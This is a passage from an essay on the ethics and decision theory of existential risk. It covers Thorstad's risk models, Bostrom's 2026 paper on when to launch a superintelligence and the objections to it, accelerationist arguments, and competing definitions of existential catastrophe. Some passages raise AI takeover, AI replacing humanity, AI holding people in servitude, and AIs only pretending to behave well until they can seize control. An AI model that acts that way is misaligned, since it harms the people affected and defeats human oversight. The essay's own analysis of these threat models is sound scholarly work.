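Growth makes survival more valuable, but far more so for people who think the risk is low. If people spread through space in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they reached would grow with the cube of time, and one would expect value to grow the same way. Even with this cubic growth, a pessimist can value a one-tenth cut in risk at only about 60 centuries like ours. Steady exponential growth would add much more. At a 20% risk per century, value would have to grow by only 25% a century for the expected total to become infinite. Thorstad answers that no such growth can last, since income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

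None of these curves includes the sudden jump that many transhumanists expect from digital minds. On Bostrom's figures from 2003, computers powered by one star could run 10²⁵ human minds at once, roughly 10¹⁵ times the present population. Suppose people built such computers around the Sun within a thousand years and the risk stayed at 20% a century throughout. They would have about an 11% chance of getting that far, yet removing a tenth of this century's risk would still be worth some ten trillion centuries like ours. Someone who believes in digital minds can therefore still think that survival has astronomical value, even if the danger never ends. But this does not restore the 2003 argument's case for accepting long delays. The future would contain far more minds but would still be short, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify delaying the jump by only five or six years.

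### The time of perils

Most pessimists reply that the danger is temporary. Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that a civilisation enters when it acquires the means to destroy itself, and leaves once it has learned to control them. Thorstad models this as N dangerous centuries, counting our own, followed by a lower risk that lasts for ever. If S is the value of the safe future, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth:

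fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The first part is always less than v, so almost everything depends on the second. With a 20% risk during the dangerous centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

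The dangerous period therefore has to be short, and the risk after it very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and would do better to enjoy the time she has. To reach the billion years in Bostrom's argument, humanity would have to bring the risk down to about one in ten million per century and keep it there.

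Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither explained how wisdom could make the world thousands of times safer. Political unity would help, because a single country has little reason to pay for protecting everyone else. But India and China each already have over 15% of the world's people, so uniting the world would make the problem less than seven times as important to their governments. For the United States, which has about 4%, the problem would become about 25 times as important.

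In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to expect existential risk to fall. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend more on safety, and under certain conditions the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments. His main objection is that consumption creates the danger in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most pessimists fear new technology. Even technology meant for safety can be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

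Space settlement would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to conquer the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

He leaves aside whether artificial intelligence could end the time of perils, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since Bostrom had argued since 2002 that a superintelligence that turned out well could help with every other danger. If one arrived this century and kept the risk close to zero for good, the dangerous period would be short and the future about as long as Bostrom supposed. Nobody has much evidence that such a system would stay both stable and benevolent for millions of years. But if superintelligence is what would end the danger, waiting for it is dangerous too,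 because the other risks continue in the meantime.

### Rejecting the moral premises

Total utilitarians also have to assume that future lives will be good. According to the Bayesian Investor Blog, the probability of a Malthusian future, in which population grows until life is barely worth living, would have to be well above 50% to change what philanthropists should do. That is right if the bad futures are worth nothing, since a 50% chance of a worthless future only halves an enormous expected value, but not if they are worse than nothing. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, pointed out that people disagree about whether an expanding civilisation would contain more happiness than misery. If net happiness and an equal amount of net misery were equally likely, a total utilitarian would have no reason to preserve the long-term future.

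Other philosophers accept that the far future matters most but doubt that this settles what people ought to do. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, asks whether longtermism might be true as a claim about value but false as a claim about duty. Greaves and MacAskill try to connect the two by arguing that duty depends partly on the stakes, so people ought to improve the far future when doing so is vastly better than the alternatives. Thorstad's model also weakens this argument by making the stakes much smaller. He regards this as good news for utilitarians, since their theory would no longer require people to neglect present poverty for the sake of remote generations.

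Bostrom's most striking numbers come from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value. Philosophers call giving such products too much weight "fanaticism". In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Haggstrom recalls writing ten years earlier about Bostrom's claim for the value of reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, and feeling "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take it literally as a guide to policy.

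Suppose someone ignores every probability below one in a million. Most published estimates of extinction this century are far higher, so extinction remains a serious concern. One donation probably changes the risk by far less than one in a million. But if a million donors each cut the risk by a hundred-millionth, together they cut it by a percentage point, and that reduction would be lost if each donor dismissed her own share as too small to count. The rule therefore makes more sense for judging a large programme than for judging each person's contribution to it.

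These objections affect Bostrom's conclusions very differently:

| Conclusion | If the risk stays at 20% a century | If only people now alive count | If one ignores very small probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction deserves serious effort | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A one-point cut in risk justifies a delay of millions of years | Falls to about five years | Falls to a little over a year | Survives |
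| A cut of a millionth of a point is worth a hundred million lives | Falls to about 500 lives | Falls to about 80 lives | The cut counts for nothing |

The figure of a little over a year assumes that people now alive would gain very long lives from a successful future. If they would not, they would lose much less from delay. The 80 lives are a hundred-millionth of the eight billion people on Earth. Thorstad himself accepts that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective enough for its benefits to living people to justify it. The case for public spending on pandemic prevention, for example, does not depend on filling the galaxy with people.

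### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom returned to the choice between speed and safety in February 2026 with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In 2003 he had written only a few paragraphs on the person-affecting view, concluding that its followers should weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. In the new paper he tried to work out how those risks compare. He left future generations for another paper, along with digital minds and other subjects he called "arcane".

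Some writers had compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom compared it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He assumed that a superintelligence would produce medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, and the alternative is never to launch, people gain life expectancy when:

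(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The high limit assumes that the medicine is certain to arrive if people survive the launch. In 2003 Bostrom had asked readers only to accept at least a 1% chance of breakthroughs that would let people already alive see the distant future. With a 1% chance of living 1,400 years and a 99% chance of living the usual 40, the average is 53.6 years and the highest acceptable risk falls to 25%. The newer argument for speed otherwise assumes less, because it needs only lives of 1,400 years on Earth, while the earlier one needed lives of perhaps billions of subjective years and vast resources from space. It still depends on the old transhumanist hope of defeating ageing.

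Never launching is an extreme alternative, so he next asked how long people should wait if the risk falls as researchers work on safety. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ the later rate of 1/1,400, p the initial risk from AI and s the rate at which safety work reduces it. The expected number of years left to a person, if the launch comes after t years, is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − pe^(−st))/m₁

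The first term counts the years lived while waiting. The second counts the years afterwards, multiplied by the chances of surviving both the wait and the launch. E(t) is highest when the risk from AI has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s). Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
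| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

A long wait is justified only when the initial risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the work is very quick, it is soon finished, so there is no need to wait long. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people go on dying.

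For a total utilitarian, deaths during the wait hardly affect total welfare, because other people will be born. The main danger in waiting is that another disaster may strike first. Binder weighs this background risk against the falling risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). Suppose that the background risk is 20% a century, that a successful superintelligence would end it, and that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A total utilitarian should then wait about 22 years, until the risk from AI is down to 2%. Someone who counts only people now alive should wait eight months and launch with the risk still at 19%.

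If there were no background danger, a total utilitarian would wait about 160 years to protect a billion-year future. After that, the benefit of another year of safety work would be smaller than the loss from another year's delay. The ten million years in *Astronomical Waste* was the longest delay that a one-percentage-point cut in risk could justify, and Bostrom never recommended waiting that long.

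Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and warned that it would be rational for selfish people to accept even more. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk, presumably because it could encourage such people to launch sooner.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom added several complications, which moved his dates without changing the general pattern. Giving less weight to distant years favours waiting, because the centuries after a launch then count for less. Risk aversion also favours waiting, since few people would stake the life they have on a coin toss that might double it. If life after the launch would be better as well as longer, people should hurry more. But once the later life is attractive enough, making it a thousand times better changes little, because the main problem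 is living to see it.

A more important change was to separate the years before anyone can build a superintelligence from the period between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expected safety work to go fastest just after researchers had built the system, because they could then test it under controlled conditions and use it to help. He thought progress would slow after a year or so. In many of his scenarios, people should therefore reach the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If they can also control how long the earlier stage lasts, it is often best to shorten it.

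He then supposed that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, but that researchers test it repeatedly and more dangerous systems fail more often. The best plan is then to launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. This only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The best launch date also differs between people. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and the poor have less to lose, so Bostrom thought giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the launch forward. Other medical progress would push it back. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait fifty years for a safer system.

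Bostrom stressed that none of this amounts to a policy. A badly designed pause might come too early, move the work into secret military programmes, or let hardware improve so much that progress would be explosive once the pause ended. It might also become permanent, which in 2002 he would have called a crunch. He preferred a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. At the time, he thought any lead was only a few months.

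### The objections to the 2026 paper

Much of the criticism was that the paper left out future generations. When Bostrom posted it on LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed and forget the qualifications.

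Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics. He thought it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the vote, and that it was useful to know how its representatives would vote. He also conceded that he did not write in a way that prevented misuse. On children, he replied that concern for them favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours haste.

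Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought the moral assumption made the answer trivial. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Bostrom's own formula offers surprising support for this argument. Under it, a generation would accept a 3.3% risk of extinction for a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 1,400 years. If twenty generations in a row took that gamble, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving.

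The two also disagreed about what people want. Bostrom thought governments care much more about their present citizens than about everyone who might live over future eons. Habryka agreed, but thought caring less about future people was very different from being indifferent to extinction. He thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Another participant cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. This is some evidence against a strong concern for the distant future, but it is far from showing that people are indifferent.

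Haggstrom also objected that a surgeon asks for the patient's consent, whereas the people who launch a superintelligence might ask nobody. He wanted at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, and doubted that a majority would accept anything like a 95% chance of death for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the comparison with surgery is much less reassuring if most people would refuse the risk.

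Some critics also thought Bostrom had left out possible outcomes. One worried that an AI might keep people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death and would lower the acceptable risk. Another proposed freezing the dying instead of hurrying, since people whom later doctors could revive would lose little by a delay. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. Cryonics had once given transhumanists a reason to want advanced technology, but if it worked and became popular, it would also give them a reason to wait for that technology.

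### The accelerationist reading

Read alone, the first half of *Astronomical Waste* makes a case for the greatest possible urgency. Effective accelerationism, a movement that gained momentum among technologists in 2023, reaches a similar conclusion. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* places the movement very close to effective altruism because their visions of the future are almost identical. They differ mostly in their beliefs about danger. Accelerationists hold that people can learn only by doing, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Max More resisted precaution for the same reason.

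Barnett gives the more careful argument. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth without intelligent life for ever, but an AI that killed everyone would still be there afterwards, and might build its own civilisation and settle the galaxy. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", terrible for the eight billion people who would die but not a loss of the vast future. On this view, one should weigh those deaths against the lives that faster medicine would save, much as Bostrom does in his 2026 paper.

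Total utilitarians cannot reject this argument just because the successors would not be human. Moravec had welcomed such successors as "mind children" in the 1980s, and Barnett sees no reason why computers could not have minds that matter morally. But the argument requires the AI's future to be worth almost exactly as much as ours. If it would be worth 99% as much on average, a takeover would still lose value equal to 1% of a billion years, and cutting its probability by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 100,000 years. Total utilitarians would also see no value in a galaxy that an AI had filled with unconscious machinery. In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one participant thought that they should concentrate almost entirely on whether aligned AIs would be more likely to want to create new conscious beings.

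Barnett answers that such differences matter only if a delay would permanently change what the AIs value. He thinks nobody can predict effects over billions of years, since experts disagree even about the effects of housing policy over twenty years. This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but the long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than most. As Habryka remarked, a country whose people are all dead no longer exists, and this will still be true in a million years. It is much harder to predict whether one more year of safety research would permanently improve an AI's values.

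Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He estimates that the longer delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, although Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives a total of about 620 million. A one-point cut in risk would save 80 million people in expectation. Barnett is therefore right to reject the ten-year delay if only people now alive count, but a total utilitarian who expects a billion-year future would easily accept it.

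Barnett's case for acceleration therefore also depends on the factual beliefs that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, noticed the failures and corrected them. He also says that current AI models behave well in the great majority of conversations and that he sees no evidence they are only pretending. Someone who expects a year of laboratory work to cut the risk by several percentage points would disagree with him even if they counted only people now alive.

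In all his examples, the technology's failures left plenty of people alive to learn from them, which an existential disaster might not do. Good behaviour in ordinary use is also weak evidence of how a system powerful enough to take control would behave, because weaker systems have never had the opportunity to take it.

A commenter called titotal objected instead that people adapt more easily to gradual change than to very rapid change. If wide use makes technology safe, this is a reason to let AI develop steadily, but not to speed it up. Guy Raveh suggested accelerating scientific tools such as AlphaFold, an AI system used in biology, while slowing language models, which are more general. This applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development within AI. Barnett doubted that it would work, because medical progress depends on factories, supply chains and much else besides discoveries.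 He argued that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because the industries needed to build them did not exist. He thought the ability to do almost any kind of work would make general-purpose agents both the most beneficial and the most dangerous.

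## 2003 to 2026: defending the study of existential risk without transhumanism

People can worry about human extinction without believing in posthumans or a billion-year future, and several of those who built or defended the field relied on neither idea. Their reasons are less dramatic than Bostrom's, and it is harder to argue from them that existential risk should come before everything else.

### Martin Rees and the Cambridge centre

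Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, the same year as Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. He gave civilisation only an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Many people then alive could expect to live through much of that century, so they had reason to fear a collapse whatever they thought about posthumans. Rees's warning did not depend on any hopes he may have had for the far future.

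Rees also drew attention to the fragility of global supply chains, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*. A catastrophe that cut off power and food would soon make cities uninhabitable, even if it did not damage them directly.

In 2012 Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The centre had close links to Oxford, and ÓhÉigeartaigh had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. But it also worked with people unlikely to join a transhumanist association. It helped set up a group for future generations in the British parliament, and Rees and the economist Partha Dasgupta organised workshops with the Vatican. In Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a philosopher from the centre discusses how Derek Parfit's writing motivated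 the modern movement.

Early writers on existential risk mostly considered hazards one at a time, asking whether each could kill everyone. Later, researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere began to study the systems that a hazard might damage. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues, including Rees, classified catastrophes by which critical system is under threat, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people might fail to stop it. The same year Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues distinguished a hazard from people's exposure and vulnerability to it.

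Someone who assesses each hazard on a list separately can underestimate the danger, as an example from Cremer and Kemp shows. Governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying does not look like a threat to civilisation by itself, but if a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped it for a long time, the warming that the particles had been masking would arrive rapidly, in a world already struggling with the first disaster.

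The same reasoning weakens an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who calculated from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any year. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the risk researcher Seth Baum objected that this ignores the fragility of modern civilisation. Our ancestors survived volcanic eruptions without depending on electricity grids or imported food, which we could lose in an eruption.

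The systems approach has not divided the field neatly into transhumanists and their opponents. Anders Sandberg, a former Extropian, co-wrote a 2024 paper with Constantin Arnscheidt, Luke Kemp and others, which argued that early research had concentrated on hazards and neglected vulnerability. The approach is much less well known than Bostrom's. In May 2021 Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers, and 24 of Liu's. They called this an imperfect comparison, and Bostrom's 2002 paper had been out sixteen years longer than Liu's.

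### Ord's five reasons

Toby Ord tried to show that people with very different moral views should all want to reduce existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020) he defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and gave five separate reasons for preventing one. EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* summarises them:

- **The present.** A catastrophe would kill everyone alive and probably make many of them suffer terribly first.
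- **The future.** It would prevent everything of value that later generations might have experienced or achieved.
- **The past.** Each generation inherits art, science and institutions from earlier ones and adds to them. Ord borrows Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, which a generation would betray by letting it end.
- **Civilisational virtues.** One can judge humanity's character as one judges a person's. Ignoring such risks would show "a staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom".
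- **Cosmic significance.** We may be the only beings in the universe who can understand it and respond to moral reasons, so nobody else could take over if we died out.

None of the five requires anyone to become posthuman, but they differ in what else they require:

| Reason | Does it need a very large future? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The present | No | A risk high enough to matter within a lifetime |
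| The future | Only to outweigh nearly everything else | The view that people who might never exist count |
| The past | No | Duties to people who have died |
| Civilisational virtues | No | The idea that humanity as a whole has a character |
| Cosmic significance | No | No other rational beings, or very few |

The argument for protecting future generations also applies if humans remain as they are. Sagan, for instance, counted 500 trillion future people, all living on Earth in unmodified bodies.

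Agreeing that extinction would be terrible does not settle how much to spend on preventing it. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, a post by someone who shares Ord's priorities, objects that existential risk matters far less on person-affecting views than on some others. An invented programme shows how much less. Suppose that a billion dollars would cut the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point:

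- Counting only the eight billion people alive, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. A charity that saves a life for $5,000 does more good.
- Counting the 10¹⁶ lives that Bostrom thought the Earth alone could support, it saves a hundred billion, at one cent each.

A donor who cares only about the present would therefore fund this programme only after better charities could use no more of her money. If it cut the risk ten times as much, she would fund it first. Her decision depends on evidence about what the programme achieves, while that evidence hardly affects the second donor's decision.

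The remaining three reasons are not quantified, so it is hard to say how much spending they justify. They might still persuade a government that it has a duty to avoid extinction, just as it may think it has a duty to preserve ancient monuments. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* makes a much stronger claim for Ord's view, that improving the long-term future is probably the best way to improve the world, whether one's ethics come from common sense, rules, virtue or a sense of wonder. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons explain why many moral theories should oppose extinction, but not why they should put the far future first. The invented programme supports their argument.

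Ord's hopes for humanity are much grander than most of his reasons for protecting it. A review in The New York Review of Books quotes his suggestion that our descendants may settle entire galaxies and explore "modes of thought beyond our present understanding". In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, he calls present-day humanity a seed that could grow into "something even more amazing". A reader can reject all of this and still accept his reasons based on the present, the past and civilisational virtue. His definition is harder to accept without these hopes, because recognising the destruction of humanity's potential requires knowing what that potential is.

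### The "techno-utopian approach"

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this a central objection to the whole field in *Democratising Risk*, first released in 2021. Cremer was then affiliated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp with the Cambridge centre, so the criticism came from inside the field. A book on global risk reprinted the paper in September 2024.

Cremer and Kemp described the field's founding outlook, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", as a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism is the view that the effects of our choices on the far future usually matter most. Anyone who holds all three beliefs will regard the failure to build a huge, technologically advanced civilisation as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that individual writers fit to different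 degrees. This is reasonable as history, but it makes their description hard to refute, since a writer who rejects one of the beliefs can still count as an example.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold these beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90% of them from men, with a median age in the early thirties. This membership survey is limited evidence for their claim, because it describes who joins a transhumanist organisation rather than who agrees with its ideas. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked, and that an unpopular theory may be true. But they object to a small, well-funded group choosing risks for everybody based on a theory that most people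 have never considered.

Ord's neutral wording does not satisfy Cremer and Kemp. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot tell whether their potential is safe before they have decided what it is. They also note that Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, although somebody who cares most about freedom or equality might disagree. They see an advantage in Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition, because readers can tell which values they are being asked to accept, while vaguer words such as "potential" may hide those values.

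To fix this, they propose dividing the subject into four parts. Two are mainly philosophical: whether human extinction would be bad, and which kinds of society would be good. The other two are mainly scientific: what might cause a global catastrophe, and what might cause extinction. A biologist could then estimate the chance that a virus will kill everyone without first deciding how many people ought to live in other galaxies.

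Cremer and Kemp also think that the field's values influence its advice. They suspect that supporters of differential technological development dismiss bans too quickly because they would count a world without advanced technology as a failure anyway. Their counterexample is the 1976 treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The treaty is a fairly weak precedent for AI, which companies can sell, but it shows that states sometimes give up a military technology.

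Some remedies might be dangerous too. In 2019 Bostrom considered the possibility that someone might invent a technology that destroys civilisation by default. One possible protection was constant worldwide surveillance, with everybody wearing a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. He was describing what safety would require under particular assumptions, a qualification his critics sometimes omit. Cremer and Kemp worry that an aspiring dictator would also ignore it. They cite a study that found more deaths when governments used more emergency powers after natural disasters, even allowing for the severity of the disaster.

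They therefore want citizens' assemblies to discuss which risks are acceptable, and ordinary citizens to approve the policies that experts recommend. They believe that diverse groups make fewer mistakes, and that voters who would bear a risk will stop experts from gambling with their lives. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues similarly want assessments of catastrophic climate change to inform open democratic deliberation.

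### Replies from the field

In a post about the paper's reception, Cremer and Kemp reported that it had gone through 28 versions and about twenty reviewers. Some senior scholars, afraid of offending the funders of effective altruism, had tried to stop them from publishing. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. In the comments, several people involved in awarding grants wrote that they welcomed the criticism, and one invited applications from people who wanted to continue it. Nobody gave an example of a funder punishing Cremer and Kemp, though public assurances do not prove that critics will get funding.

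A critical commenter thought the paper covered too much and often asserted claims without arguing for them. In particular, it hardly considered the case for differential technological development and did not discuss how future generations could take part in a democratic decision. The second omission is serious because an assembly of living citizens might accept a slight risk of extinction in return for cheaper energy or longer lives, and future generations, who have the most to lose, would have no vote.

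Another reply was that much more modest values lead to similar policies. Suppose someone wants eight billion unmodified humans to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and gives each future person only 1% of the weight of a person alive today. If each person lives for a century, there will be a thousand more generations, or eight trillion people. At 1% each, they count for as much as 80 billion people now. Extinction would also kill the eight billion people alive today, so it would be about eleven times as bad as their deaths alone. That is enough to make preventing it a high priority without any transhumanism.

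This reply works well for extinction but does not answer the complaint about Bostrom's other categories, since the same person would be happy if humanity stayed on Earth and never became anything else.

### Recent definitions of existential catastrophe

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) argues that defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone is too narrow. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level forever. A totalitarian government might use advanced technology to make itself permanent, or extreme climate change might greatly reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Humanity would survive in each case, but anyone who studies extinction because it would be so bad has much the same reason to study these outcomes.

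She prefers a definition that uses expected value. An event is an existential catastrophe if:

expected value lost through the event > α × expected value lost through immediate, painless extinction

Here α is a large fraction. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, extinction would reduce this to zero, and α is 90%. An event is then a catastrophe if it leaves an expected value of less than 10. Greaves accepts that the exact fraction is arbitrary, since the concept is vague.

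The definition also shows what is wrong with measuring potential by the best future still possible. Suppose a seemingly permanent dictatorship has a 1% chance of being overthrown, a free future is worth 100, and life under the dictatorship is worth nothing. The best possible future is still worth 100, so by this measure no potential has been lost. But if people were previously confident of a free future, the expected value has fallen from 100 to 1. Greaves concludes that "potential" makes sense only if it means roughly the same as expected value.

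Greaves's formula leaves open what is valuable, so a total utilitarian can put in the sum of well-being and somebody else can put in justice or artistic achievement. Cremer and Kemp, by contrast, want to keep values out of the study of risk. The two proposals are partly compatible, because Greaves also suggests that scientists study particular events separately, in less evaluative terms. *Existential risk assessment*, a reply to Baum on the Cambridge centre's website, raises a related concern that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be both normative and non-normative. A reader may then mistake a value judgement for a forecast.

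### A contented society without advanced technology

The definitions disagree about a case from Cremer and Kemp, in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. The case is most favourable if we also suppose that there are ten billion of them, that they are free, and that they keep modern medicine. The last condition addresses an objection from one critic of the paper, who said that nearly half of all children died before industrialisation, so a contented society without antibiotics would be hard to believe in.

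| Definition | Is this society an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes, because nobody becomes posthuman |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Yes, because it never reaches technological maturity |
| Ord, 2020 | Probably, though it depends on what humanity's potential is |
| Greaves, with total utilitarian values | Yes, if some event rules out a much larger future |
| Extinction only | No, at least while the society lasts |

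Cremer and Kemp complain that the original definition treats this society and a nuclear war that kills everyone as equally bad. That is not quite right, because the definition only puts them in the same category. Even a total utilitarian would greatly prefer the contented society, which has room for 10¹⁷ lives of a century each, to extinction. The complaint does apply to maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb, which gives no reason to prefer one future to the other because neither is an "okay outcome".

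Under Greaves's definition, the society's history matters. Suppose a world government passes a law that makes technological progress impossible forever. Before the law, there was perhaps a one in a billion chance that people would settle the reachable universe, which Bostrom thought could hold 10³² biological lives. That chance amounted to 10²³ lives in expectation, a million times as many as the society will ever contain. A total utilitarian must therefore call the law a catastrophe. But if each generation instead prefers to leave things as they are, it may be impossible to identify an event that caused the loss. Greaves says one could regard never settling space as a "non-event", and so not as a catastrophe, even if settling it would have been enormously good.

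People who care only about those now alive would judge the law by how much those people would lose. If people now alive had a 1% chance of living another 1,400 years and otherwise expected to live another 40, losing that chance would cut their remaining life expectancy by about a quarter. That is a serious loss, but a smaller fraction than Greaves has in mind.

The extinction-only definition gives the answer most people would probably expect, but it has its own difficulties. Everyone will die out eventually, so Greaves adds that the extinction must be "premature". The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within several billion years, but a more advanced society might have escaped. If "premature" means earlier than physics requires, the contented society still ends in an existential catastrophe. Avoiding this result requires deciding how long a society must last before its extinction no longer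 counts as premature.

It is also unclear who has to survive. Cremer and Kemp want to study *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask existing people what they want. But *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Bostrom's view that the biological species may not be what we have reason to value. If our descendants gradually altered themselves until they could no longer have children with people like us, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct even though nobody had been killed. Cremer and Kemp can accept this because they leave open whether extinction is bad, but anyone who defines a catastrophe as the end of the species would have to call this gradual change a catastrophe.

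Cremer and Kemp also disagree with Ord about whether the contented society could last. According to them, he thinks that giving up further technology would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". He estimates the natural risk at one in ten thousand per century, which means people would survive for about a million years on average but would have almost no chance of lasting a billion. Cremer and Kemp reply that people could build defences against asteroids and volcanoes without developing every other dangerous technology. If they are right, natural risks need not destroy the contented society, and only a judgement about value could make it a disaster.

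Cremer and Kemp suggest a compromise that would suit many purposes. Researchers could study extinction together with a list of futures that almost every theory of value rejects. The list would include permanent tyranny but not the contented society. This subject would be narrower than Bostrom's, but it would cover most of the dangers that people in the field work on.

### Extinction as a question of fact

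ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review is an example of studying existential risk with its ethics set aside. He still quotes Bostrom's 2013 definition, but limits himself as far as possible to "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" Few of the familiar dangers seem able to cause extinction alone. He cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, but thinks it unlikely to cause extinction directly. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone.

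He is less confident about new technologies. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and predators might be unable to eat them. In a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% probability to advanced AI causing human extinction or an equally bad outcome. Their answers depended partly on their values, because they had to decide what would be as bad as extinction.

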